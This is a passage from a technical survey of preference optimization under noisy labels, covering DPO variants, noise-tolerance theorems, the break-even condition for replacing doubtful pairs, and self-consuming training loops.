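The same table shows that degrading answers also shortened them. In all 64 pairs made from liked answers, the chosen response was longer, with an average length of 650 against 400 for the rejected one. In pairs made from disliked answers, the chosen response was more often shorter. Xu and colleagues balanced the lengths when sampling pairs for training. Otherwise, a model could have learned to pick the chosen response in pairs made from liked answers by length alone.

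They used the pairs to train a reward model, which they added to several others in reinforcement learning. Compared with the same setup without it, average answer length fell from 573 to 412, but the honesty score also fell, from 0.830 to 0.779. In a live test, the completion rate, which they treat as a sign of user retention, was 70.2% for the new system and 64.0% for the baseline. This is evidence that users liked the system, but it doesn't show that its medical answers were more accurate.

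### Labeling by construction

The simplest way to get a label is to pair a strong model's response with a weak model's and assume that the strong model's is better. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its open Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), following an earlier approach called delta learning. The institute took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about one-fiftieth as many parameters, without using a judge to compare them.

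The idea behind delta learning is that the difference between two paired responses matters more than the quality of either one. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model to imitate Qwen3 32B's outputs, it got worse, because it had little left to learn from them by imitation. The same outputs became useful once paired with much worse ones.

The team also tried the more usual approach, in which a judge ranks responses from many models. They compared the resulting datasets on a 7-billion-parameter model:

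| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| none | 51.9 |
| data from the previous Olmo generation | 55.5 |
| better response models, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 |
| the same, always including weaker models | 56.3 |
| the same, also rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| judged pairs and Qwen pairs combined | 60.4 |

Better response models and a newer judge did not improve results by themselves. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that all the responses had become so good that the pairs lacked contrast. Making the rejected responses worse restored the gains. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that wrong answers from smaller models are more useful. Some losses don't show in the averages. With the Qwen pairs alone, the score on a mathematics test rose from 65.5 to 79.1, but the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise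 instructions, fell from 83.2 to 78.6. Adding the judged pairs raised the IFEval score to 83.0.

This advice to maximize contrast seems to conflict with the moderate gaps that He and colleagues recommend. The difference may come from the models each team used. He and colleagues drew on a varied pool, which could supply many pairs with large gaps, whereas the Olmo team's new pool consisted mostly of strong models, whose responses may have differed less. Some contrast is probably necessary, and the best amount may depend on the model and the task.

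Large models also write longer responses. Before any filtering, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. For the judged pairs the figure was 538 tokens, so using a judge did not solve the problem. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks at first, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise one, which also performed better after later reinforcement learning.

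A pair labeled by construction is wrong whenever the weaker model gives the better response. This should be rare in mathematics, but model size is a less reliable guide to which response is better on safety prompts. If a small model refuses to give out a private address and a large one provides it, training on the pair favors disclosing the address. About a tenth of the prompts in the data for Olmo's general chat models came from safety datasets. On the team's safety tests, Qwen3 32B scored 81.6, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo chat model scored 92.1 before preference training and 88.9 after it. The chosen responses may have contributed to this drop, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, and nobody has isolated the cause.

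### Cost and independence

The earlier example of loss-guided selection had 12,800 doubtful pairs to replace. Here is roughly what each method would need for the same job, using the published settings:

| Method | New responses or edits | Scores, comparisons or checks | Outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO | 38,400 | 64,000 implicit rewards | none |
| Statistical rejection sampling | 819,200 | 857,600 | reward model |
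| Judge scoring eight responses | 102,400 | 102,400 | judge and other response models |
| Bridging | 12,800 | none | editor |
| Quark's rewriting | 12,800 | 25,600 | analysing model, rewriter and judge |
| Strong against weak model | 25,600 | none | two response models |

These counts exaggerate the differences in cost. Rejection sampling yields four pairs per prompt, and the reward model generates only one token per comparison. Liu and colleagues found that sampling and scoring took less than 10% of total training time. But an edit by a large commercial model can cost more than dozens of samples from a small one. ROPO's main saving is that it needs no other model, which matters most where no reliable judge exists, such as in a specialized field or a language with little training data.

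ROPO's drawback is that it has no independent check on the model's mistakes. An outside model can provide one only if its errors come from a different source. A reward model trained on the same noisy labels is therefore a weaker check than a judge trained on other data. Bridging uses an outside editor but still depends on the original label.

Combining the two approaches would take little extra work. An outside judge could compare the two responses in each pair that ROPO selects, which would take 12,800 comparisons, and developers could discard the pairs on which the judge and the model disagree. This would catch many of the model's errors in judging responses, but not those the judge also makes.

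## What the noise-tolerance theorems prove and what they leave out

Most theorems about preference training with wrong labels concern loss functions and assume that every label is equally likely to be reversed. Under that assumption, training can recover the right ranking of responses even when a large share of the labels are wrong. The theorems guarantee less about how strong a preference is, and none of them shows that a regenerated pair has the right label.

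### What random flips do to DPO

Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and that each label then flips with a probability of 30%. The share of labels favouring A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. For a true share $p$ and a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the share in the noisy labels is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

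The DPO loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share in the labels, so if 30% of labels are flipped, the model learns an 80% preference as 62%. Liang and colleagues prove this for an ideal case with unlimited labels and a model that can fit any probability. The margin falls from 1.39 to 0.49, and the model learns even a unanimous preference as only 70%.

The right-hand side of the formula shows that flips move the share towards one half but never past it, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. In the ideal case, ordinary DPO therefore still ranks A above B but underestimates the strength of the preference. But real datasets usually contain only one label per pair, so a flexible model can memorize a wrong label instead of averaging it with correct ones. This probably explains much of the damage that noise does in practice.

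The formula also implies that no loss function can by itself separate label noise from real disagreement. If 62% of the labels favour A, that could come from an 80 to 20 split in people's preferences with 30% of labels flipped, a 62 to 38 split with no flips, or unanimous preference for A with 38% flipped. Each of the methods below therefore either makes an extra assumption or does not estimate how strong the preference is.

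### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that the flip rate is known. Writing $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss, they replace it with

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\ell(-m)$ is the loss the pair would have with its labels swapped. Subtracting part of it cancels the average effect of the flips. For example, a pair whose margin is 2 under the correct label has a DPO loss of 0.13. With a flip rate of 30%, the new loss is −1.37 if the label is correct and 3.63 if it has flipped. The average, weighted 70 to 30, is again 0.13. The same holds for any margin, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss unbiased.

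They then bound how far the trained model's average reward can fall short of the best possible. In the simplest case, the shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of trained parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this bound constant as noise increases takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data: 2.8 times as much at 20% noise, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The formula leaves out large constants, one of which grows exponentially with the largest margin the model can produce. It therefore shows how the cost of noise grows but can't predict the reward of a particular model.

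The reward bound applies to a log-linear model, in which training changes only the last layer and the features below it stay fixed. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the original responses are varied enough to reveal the effect of every feature. Chowdhury and colleagues have a more general result for networks in which training changes every layer, but its error bound includes a term that more data does not reduce.

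Developers rarely know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out data. A wrong value changes what the model learns. In the example with an 80% preference and a 30% flip rate, a model trained with the rate set to 20% learns a 70% preference. With the rate set to 40%, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the model towards 100%.

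The assumption of a known rate makes more sense in privacy research. *SquareχPO* (2025) points out that this noise model is essentially equivalent to randomized response, which protects people's answers by flipping some of them at random, at a rate the designers choose.

Robust DPO gives every pair more weight than DPO does, including pairs with wrong labels. The added weight is $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.75 at a noise rate of 30%. A pair with a margin of −3 then has a weight of 1.70 instead of 0.95, and a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.80 instead of 0.05. The method relies on a larger number of correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. If a dataset has only one prompt about hiring and its label is wrong, there may be little to outweigh it.

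### Losses that keep the ranking but not the strength

ROPO's regularizer, $\sigma(-m)$, does not need a flip rate. Its values at $m$ and $-m$ add up to 1, so if a model's average loss on correct labels is $R$, its average loss on randomly flipped labels is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon$$

At any flip rate below one half, flipped labels shrink the differences in loss between models, but the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the correct ones. This argument doesn't require the model to fit every pair, so it is more general than the observation that DPO keeps the ranking in the ideal case. Nishimori and colleagues prove the result for symmetric losses in general.

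If a learned reward ranks all responses correctly, training on it provably produces a model with a higher average true reward than the reference model. The proof that noisy labels can yield a correct ranking assumes unlimited data that include every possible pair of responses. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each a third of the time, for an average of 2. If the learned rewards are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the ranking is correct, but training with $\beta = 1$ raises the average only to 2.07.

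The drawback of this tolerance is the all-or-nothing optimum described earlier. The regularizer's average value is $p'(1-q) + (1-p')q$, where $q$ is the model's probability that A is preferred. This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is always at one end. Nishimori and colleagues note that no symmetric loss can recover the exact size of rewards.

If training continued indefinitely, a model would become as certain that people prefer one answer about a gold necklace as that they prefer a refusal to reveal someone's home address. Stopping early preserves some of the difference in certainty, because the average update from a pair on which people split 60 to 40 is only a fifth as large as the update from a unanimous pair.

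Mixing in the DPO loss, as ROPO does, gives up part of the guarantee. The table shows the probability that a model trained with each loss would assign to A, calculated from the formulas for the ideal case.

| Loss | 80% prefer A, correct labels | 80% prefer A, 30% flips | 60% prefer A, correct labels | 60% prefer A, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80% | 62% | 60% | 54% |
| Robust DPO, rate set to 30% | 100% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
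| ROPO's regularizer alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ROPO's full loss ($\alpha = 14$) | 98% | 91% | 88% | 75% |

When people are split 60 to 40, flips move the optimum of ROPO's full loss by 13 points and DPO's by 6. Liang and colleagues' noise-tolerance theorem therefore covers ROPO's regularizer but not its full loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues likewise say that ROPO is not fully noise-tolerant. All four losses still rank A above B in every column.

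### Telling wrong labels from right ones

Filtering requires more than a correct ranking, because it has to identify individual wrong labels. ROPO's filter is based on a theorem that the best weights are all 0 or 1 when no two pairs have the same loss. The theorem does not involve noise, so it would also hold for a dataset with no errors.

Two other theorems address whether the dropped pairs are mislabeled. For example, 60% of people might prefer the better response in each of two pairs, one labeled correctly and the other with its label reversed. When 30% of labels are flipped, the best DPO model gives the correct label a probability of 54% and the reversed label 46%. If the model's probabilities are off by 4 points, both labels can end up at 50%, and the pairs' losses can't be used to tell which label is wrong. The best model under the regularizer gives the correct label 100% and the reversed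 label 0%, so a gap can remain despite errors of up to 50 points.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the regularizer is much better at separating wrong labels from right ones, but in this example both theorems' thresholds require only that the model has begun to move in the right direction on both pairs. Before training, the model gives every label 50%, which is 4 points from the DPO optimum and 50 points from the regularizer's. The regularizer's advantage is that the gap between right and wrong labels can keep growing. Under DPO, the gap stops at 8 points, and small errors can easily hide a gap of that size.

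Both theorems also measure distance from the ideal optimum, where wrong labels are averaged with correct ones. A model that has memorized a reversed label may be far from that optimum, in which case neither theorem guarantees that the label will stand out.

### Estimating the chance that a label is correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is instead of assuming one known rate. If the model gives a label the probability $q$ and the annotator is right with probability $r$, the chance that the label is correct is

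$$w = \frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)(1-r)}$$

The discriminatory label in the garage example had a margin of −2, so $q$ is about 0.12. If the annotator is right 70% of the time, $w$ is 0.24. RE-PO uses these values in training, then sets each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels. It repeats these two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of annotator reliability converge to the true values if the model's probabilities are exactly right and there are unlimited labels. Suppose the model correctly gives one response in every pair a 90% chance of being preferred, and an annotator is right 70% of the time. If the initial estimate of the annotator's reliability is 90%, the next three estimates are 82%, 76% and 73%, and later ones approach 70%.

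However, training is meant to produce correct probabilities, and the theorem does not show that a model will reach them by learning from noisy labels. If the model has picked up an annotator's preference for long answers, RE-PO will tend to rate that annotator as reliable.

Wang, Liu and colleagues take a related approach in their unbiased DPO loss, UDPO:

$$-\log\frac{e^{m} + a}{e^{m} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

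Apart from a constant, this equals $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)]$, the negative log-probability of seeing the label after random flips. RE-PO's version of DPO maximizes the same probability but replaces $\varepsilon$ with an estimated error rate for each annotator. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this expression in 2024 but rejected it as biased, because its average value differs from the DPO loss on correct labels. With the right flip rate, that difference does not move the minimum, which is still at the true preference (80% in the earlier example).

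Under the shared formula, the pull on a pair whose label looks wrong is $w - q$, which is 0.12 for the garage pair, compared with 0.88 under DPO. With an up-to-date value of $w$, training turns towards the opposite preference, as Cao and colleagues describe for noisy labels, only if the annotator is wrong more than half the time. Otherwise, the wrong label still pulls in its own direction, but more weakly.

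Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that UDPO still has the right optimum if developers set the flip rate too high, but the proof assumes that everyone agrees on the better response. The right preference for that response is then 100%, so developers can safely guess high. When people disagree, a high guess can erase the minority view. If 60% of people prefer A and the labels record this accurately, setting the flip rate to 40% trains the model towards a 100% preference for A.

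### Noise that depends on content

Wang, Liu and colleagues extend their result to flip rates that differ from pair to pair. Developers would set the rate to at least the highest flip rate in the dataset. The extension again assumes that everyone agrees on which response is better, and it requires every pair's flip rate to be below one half.

A consistent bias can easily violate the second condition. Suppose annotators always choose the longer response, and the longer response is better in 80% of pairs. Only 20% of the labels are wrong overall, but every label is wrong among pairs where the shorter response is better. Training with any of these losses cannot recover the correct preferences for those pairs from the labels alone.

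Nishimori and colleagues consider noise whose flip rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. They show that randomly swapping the order of responses turns the two rates into a single average rate. This works if the original order had nothing to do with the content. One of their motivating examples is an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's whatever their quality. If GPT-4's response always comes first, the errors all fall on pairs where GPT-3.5 did better. Swapping makes the flip rate look uniform, but the errors remain on those pairs. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes noise unrelated to content, and they give the realistic counterexample that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are similar.

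### Limited data and short training

The theorems of Liang and colleagues and of Nishimori and colleagues describe the best model given unlimited data. Im and Li (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) instead study ordinary losses, including DPO and IPO, after a limited number of training steps on a finite dataset.

They represent each prompt by its embedding, the list of numbers that the model computes from the text. The prompts form two groups. In one group the right answer is a particular token, and in the other it is a different token. The embeddings in each group cluster around a common direction, with a parameter $\gamma$ for how tightly they cluster. If the groups are far enough apart, training will very probably leave only a tiny error rate on new prompts, as long as the flip rate is at most

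$$\frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $C$ is a constant that the informal version of the theorem leaves unspecified. If $C$ were 1, a dataset of 10,000 pairs could tolerate 41% flips with $\gamma = 1$ but only 17% with $\gamma = 0.2$.

The idea behind the result is that early training separates the groups along the line between their average embeddings. On average, random flips scale the pull along this line by $1-2\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. Chance variation does change the direction, but less so as the dataset grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the data needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which matches the effect of noise in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. Raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% therefore requires about four times as much data.

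Im and Li checked their assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B, using sets of statements that express particular behaviours. The lengths of the embeddings varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the group's mean was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The distance between the groups was 18.3 for willingness to make acausal trades but only 5.1 for the desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy on the safety behaviour fell sooner as noise increased. A dataset's average noise rate can therefore be harmless for one topic but damaging for another.

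The theorem's setting is much simpler than ordinary preference training because every prompt has the same two possible answers, each a single token. The theorem is also about whether the model ranks new pairs correctly, not whether it writes good responses.

### Whether any theorem covers regenerated pairs

In their preprint, Liang and colleagues prove theorems about ROPO's weights and losses. They also describe a regeneration procedure and give reasons to expect it to help, but they prove no theorem about it, and their convergence argument does not cover it.

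The convergence argument applies to alternating between training and filtering. Training lowers the total loss of the selected pairs, and filtering lowers it again by selecting pairs with smaller losses. The total can't fall below zero, so it must converge, but this doesn't prove that the selected labels are correct. The argument also assumes that training never raises the total, which training on small batches doesn't guarantee.

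The convergence argument holds only for a fixed dataset, but regeneration changes the dataset between rounds. In the earlier example with 64,000 pairs, suppose the 51,200 retained pairs have an average loss of 0.45, for a total of 23,040. ROPO then adds 12,800 new pairs. If their average loss is 1.02, the total rises to 36,096, and the next round of training starts there. New pairs arrive after every round, so the argument doesn't rule out the total rising and falling indefinitely. This gap in the published argument isn't evidence that ROPO is unstable in practice. Long-run convergence may also matter little, since Liang and colleagues report results for at most three passes over the data.

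Developers could restore part of the guarantee by training only on the 51,200 pairs with the lowest losses after each regeneration. The retained pairs would still be available, so adding new ones could never raise the total loss of the selected pairs. But this method would favor new pairs whose labels agree with the model, whether or not those labels were right.

Filtering also undermines the assumption of random flips. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are flipped at random, and the filter drops 20 pairs, including 12 with flipped labels. Eight flipped labels remain among 80 pairs, so the noise rate falls from 20% to 10%. But those eight are the flipped labels the model scored as most plausible, so they are not a random sample. From the second round on, the theorems about random flips do not strictly apply, even without regeneration.

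Errors in regenerated pairs are further from random because a new pair's label is wrong when the model misjudges the responses, and the model will tend to misjudge responses to similar prompts in the same way. On some topics, more than half of the new labels could be wrong, which exceeds the limit in all of these theorems. Im and Li leave open how their results would extend to training that takes in new feedback along the way.

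Estimating label reliability would not solve this problem if the same model supplied the probabilities. The new pair in the garage example had a margin of 3, so the model gives its label a 95% chance of being correct. If we treat the pair as coming from an annotator who is right 70% of the time, RE-PO's formula raises this to 98%. The formula would give the same figure even if the new response were better, because ROPO has already chosen the pair on which the model is most confident.

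Some theoretical work allows for much worse corruption than random flips. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change up to a fixed share of it, including both responses and labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also adopts a strong corruption model from robust statistics, while *SquareχPO* considers only corrupted labels.

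A corruption model that allows changes to the responses can also describe regeneration, since a repair program reads the dataset and changes some of the pairs. But a worst-case guarantee under such a model must hold even if the replacements are adversarial. It could bound the harm that bad replacements do to a suitably designed method, but it could not show that replacing a pair is better than deleting it.

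## When replacement pairs add more error than they remove

Replacing doubtful pairs can leave a dataset cleaner than keeping them would, but noisier than deleting them would. The outcome depends on how often the new pairs are wrong.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a filter removes a share $\rho$ of the dataset. Let $\gamma$ be the noise rate among the removed pairs, $\kappa$ the noise rate among the kept pairs, and $\delta$ the replacement error rate. The dataset's noise rate is then

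$$\text{no change: } (1-\rho)\kappa + \rho\gamma \qquad \text{deletion: } \kappa \qquad \text{replacement: } (1-\rho)\kappa + \rho\delta$$

Replacement changes the noise rate by $\rho(\delta-\gamma)$ compared with no change, and by $\rho(\delta-\kappa)$ compared with deletion. It lowers the noise rate compared with no change if the new pairs have a lower error rate than the pairs they replace ($\delta < \gamma$), but compared with deletion only if they have a lower error rate than the pairs the filter keeps ($\delta < \kappa$). The second condition is stricter for any useful filter, because the pairs it keeps have a lower error rate than the pairs it flags ($\kappa < \gamma$).

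In the earlier example, 20 of 100 pairs have wrong labels. The filter removes 20 pairs, and 12 of them are wrong, the same share that Liang and colleagues found.

| Treatment of the 20 pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Noise rate | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 100 | 20 | 20% | 36 |
| flip the labels | 100 | 16 | 16% | 46 |
| delete | 80 | 8 | 10% | 51 |
| replace, 30% wrong | 100 | 14 | 14% | 52 |
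| replace, 10% wrong | 100 | 10 | 10% | 64 |

Judged by noise rate alone, replacement beats deletion here only if less than 10% of the new pairs are wrong. This threshold is the error rate among the kept pairs, so it falls with a better filter and rises with a noisier dataset. If the filter caught 18 of the 20 wrong labels, the threshold would be 2.5%. If 40 labels were wrong and the filter still caught 12, the threshold would be 35%, so replacements that are wrong 30% of the time would give a lower noise rate than deletion.

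The noise rate doesn't reflect that replacement keeps more data than deletion. The last column of the table accounts for this with the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which $n$ pairs with noise rate $\varepsilon$ are worth $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. On this measure, replacement breaks even with deletion at an error rate of about 31% instead of 10%.

However, that calculation assumes that errors are random and all prompts are equally useful. If five of the 20 removed pairs are the only ones about hiring, deleting them leaves no examples on that topic. Replacements that are wrong 30% of the time at random would leave three or four correct ones. But if the model gets all five wrong in the same way, replacing the pairs would be worse than deleting them.

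### Is the model's own response really worse?

In every new pair, ROPO labels the original response as better than the model's new one. Results on TL;DR suggest that this label is often wrong. GPT-4 compared summaries by the finished ROPO models with the dataset's chosen summaries, and the models won about 76 to 79% of the time, with ties counted as half. If ROPO had made pairs from those summaries, about three in four labels would have been wrong.

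The rule becomes less reliable as the model improves. On TL;DR with 20% of the labels flipped, the Llama-2-7B model won 58% of comparisons with the dataset's own responses after one pass over the data and 78% after three. The other two datasets don't allow this check because Liang and colleagues compared those models with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

ROPO, though, pairs the original with whichever of three new responses has the lowest implicit reward, which should produce fewer errors than picking one at random. The main text of the ROPO preprint gives no replacement error rate, but the win rates allow a rough lower bound. Even if the implicit reward always identified the worst of the three responses, the label would be wrong whenever all three were better than the original. If a model wins a share $w$ of comparisons overall, three independent samples for the same prompt will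 all win at least $w^3$ of the time, and more often if the model does better on some prompts than on others. That gives an error rate of at least 44% for the finished models and at least 20% for the Llama model after one pass.

These figures assume that GPT-4 judges correctly, that ROPO keeps the dataset's chosen summary, and that the repaired prompts are typical. They could be too high for a dataset with stronger original responses, but they are well above the 10% needed to lower the noise rate in the example. The implicit reward also won't always identify the worst response.

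A fixed rule can also fail when the responses labelled as better come from a strong model. In the dataset orca_dpo_pairs, the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is always labelled as better than the alternative. For Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial on data-labelling software, GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses in all 12,859 pairs. It rated the rejected response higher in about 2,000 pairs and gave tied ratings in about 4,000. Excluding ties, its ratings contradicted the rule in about 23% of pairs. The rule's true error rate could be higher, since LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model family.

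The damage from a wrong rule may still be modest. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family over its own. Most of these labels were presumably wrong, because the smaller model is much weaker. The average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 63.2, whereas training with the labels reversed raised it to 64.3. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the drop was larger, from 24.9 to 22.9.

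A more serious problem could arise if the original and new responses differ consistently. In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. It wrote 81.1 after DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two, and 1.1 when the labels were reversed. Since ROPO always marks the new response as worse, a small but consistent difference in length or style between the dataset's responses and the model's could grow in the same way.

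Comparing groups of responses can make a fixed rule more reliable. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024), models trained on the assumption that Llama 3 70B gives better responses than Llama 3 8B did clearly worse than models trained on GPT-4o's labels, but the gap narrowed when each side of a comparison contained two or three responses. If the larger model gives the better response 75% of the time and quality is normally distributed, the average of three of its responses is better 88% of the time. But this helps only if the rule is right on average. If a rule marks the model's own summaries as worse when they are better 77% of the time, comparing groups of three would raise its error rate from 77% to about 90%.

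### What the rule trains the model towards

Always marking the model's response as worse than the dataset's amounts to training the model to imitate the dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse SPIN and similar methods as a game between two players. One learns a reward that separates the dataset's responses from the model's, and the other changes the model so that its responses score higher. Ideally, the two kinds of response become indistinguishable. Li and colleagues point out that the training signal becomes unreliable when the model's response is at least as good as the dataset's.

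This brings a weak model closer to the dataset's level, but it can make a stronger model worse. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* acknowledges that a fixed set of human responses limits SPIN's performance. ROPO's models outperformed the dataset's chosen summaries on TL;DR, probably because most of their training pairs still reflected annotators' preferences between two existing responses.

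If the new response is identical to the original, the two implicit rewards cancel and the pair has no effect on training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) uses this case to explain why SPIN can become unstable. Li and colleagues instead propose penalizing large rewards, which limits how far the model can separate its own responses from the dataset's. In their experiments, this improved on earlier self-play methods.

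### How accurate the selection has to be

Even a poor labelling rule can produce useful data if a later step rejects enough of the wrong pairs. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how accurate that step must be. They consider generated data in which a share $p$ of the labels is wrong. A verifier, which can be a person or another model, keeps each correct example with probability $\phi$ and each wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones among those kept if

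$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and learns the exact opposite of the right labels above it. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so a verifier can be useful even if it is far from perfect.

By the same calculation, if the rule mislabels 77% of random TL;DR pairs, the selection step must keep mislabeled pairs less than 30% as often as correctly labeled ones for most of the kept labels to be right. To bring the error rate below the 10% in the earlier example, it must keep them only about 3% as often.

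The theorem assumes a linear classifier, idealized data and a separate decision on each example, which is a much simpler setting than preference training. ROPO, by contrast, has to keep one of six candidates for every prompt, even if all six are wrong. The theorem's threshold is also less sharp when data is limited. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

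They also tested whether a model can select its own best outputs. They trained a small transformer to calculate matrix eigenvalues, a task with checkable answers. When the model generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was accurate to within 1% in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than a single generated answer.

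Self-selection worked on news summarization. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of the articles in a dataset, used it to summarize all of them, and kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. A model trained on these summaries outperformed the one that wrote them. Selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3 model was no better than random selection, even though that model wrote better summaries itself.

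In the eigenvalue task, the model chooses among answers to one problem, whereas in summarization it chooses which articles to learn from, many of them new to it. ROPO chooses among candidates for a single prompt, which is more like the eigenvalue task, where self-selection failed. The comparison is imperfect because ROPO uses implicit rewards instead of raw probabilities, and these rewards also reflect what the model has learned from preference labels.

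### Why low-loss pairs have little influence

ROPO keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, but pairs with a low loss have a small effect on training. With $\alpha = 14$, the weight is 0.17 at a margin of 3, compared with 1.0 at a margin of 0, where the model rates both responses equally. Twenty new pairs with a margin of 3 therefore affect training about as much as three or four pairs with a margin of 0. Their influence shrinks further as training raises the margin, and at a margin of 5 the weight is only about 0.02.

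In the garage example, the mislabeled pair had a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.59, while its replacement has a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.17. Removing the mislabeled pair ends a fairly strong pull in the wrong direction, and the replacement adds a weaker pull in the right one. At that point in training, deleting the pair without replacing it would provide most of the benefit.

The small weight also limits the harm if the new label is wrong. A wrong replacement has less than a third as much influence on training as the wrong pair it replaced. Replacing a correct pair with a wrong one is worse, because it removes a strong correction to the model's mistaken preference and adds a weak reinforcement of it.

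These weights apply only while the reference model stays the same. If developers make the current model the new reference before the next pass, every margin returns to zero and every pair has a weight of about 1.0. The new pairs then count as much as any others, whether or not their labels are right. Even without a reset, selected pairs with small or negative margins keep a substantial weight. At a margin of 1, for example, the weight is 0.75.

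### What repeated selection does to a model

When a model trains repeatedly on selections from its own output, small effects can build up. Most of the theory covers many more rounds than ROPO's three passes, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of change than its size.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which a model generates $K$ outputs, a person picks one, and the model trains on the picks. People choose according to a version of the Bradley-Terry model for more than two options. If $K$ is very large, the model after $t$ rounds is

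$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model and $r$ the reward. This is the formula for the best RLHF model with $\beta = 1/t$, so each round weakens the restraint that keeps the model near its starting point. After three rounds, an output with a reward one point higher than another's has become 20 times as likely relative to it. After ten rounds, the factor is about 22,000. With a small $K$ the change is slower, because no output's probability can rise more than $K$-fold in one round.

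Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises towards the highest level the starting model can reach, while the variation in reward falls to zero. The model improves by the standard of whoever chooses the responses, but it stops producing responses that score lower.

This loop is closer to methods that use a reward model to choose good responses than to ROPO, which uses the new response as a bad example. ROPO could still reinforce its own past changes, because it tends to pick the new response that training has already suppressed most and then suppress it further.

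In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse preference pairs directly, mainly for IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and the model starts by giving each half the time. With a strength setting of 1, their formula implies that the model gives A 57% of the time after one round. If each round's model becomes the reference for the next, A reaches 95% after ten rounds and keeps rising, even though only 80% of people prefer it. With a fixed reference model, A would stay at 57%.

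Chen and colleagues show that training can also swing back and forth indefinitely if people's preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. DPO has similar problems, and the risk is greatest when updates are large and most new pairs come from the current model. These results assume that the labels reflect true preferences, so these problems can arise even with no replacement error.

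#### The stabilizing effect of original data

Keeping original data in the training set makes the loop more stable. In Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, if a fifth of the training data is responses each picked from three candidates and the rest comes from the starting model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from that model never exceeds 0.69. With the same share of picked responses, the divergence is guaranteed to stay bounded for up to four candidates.

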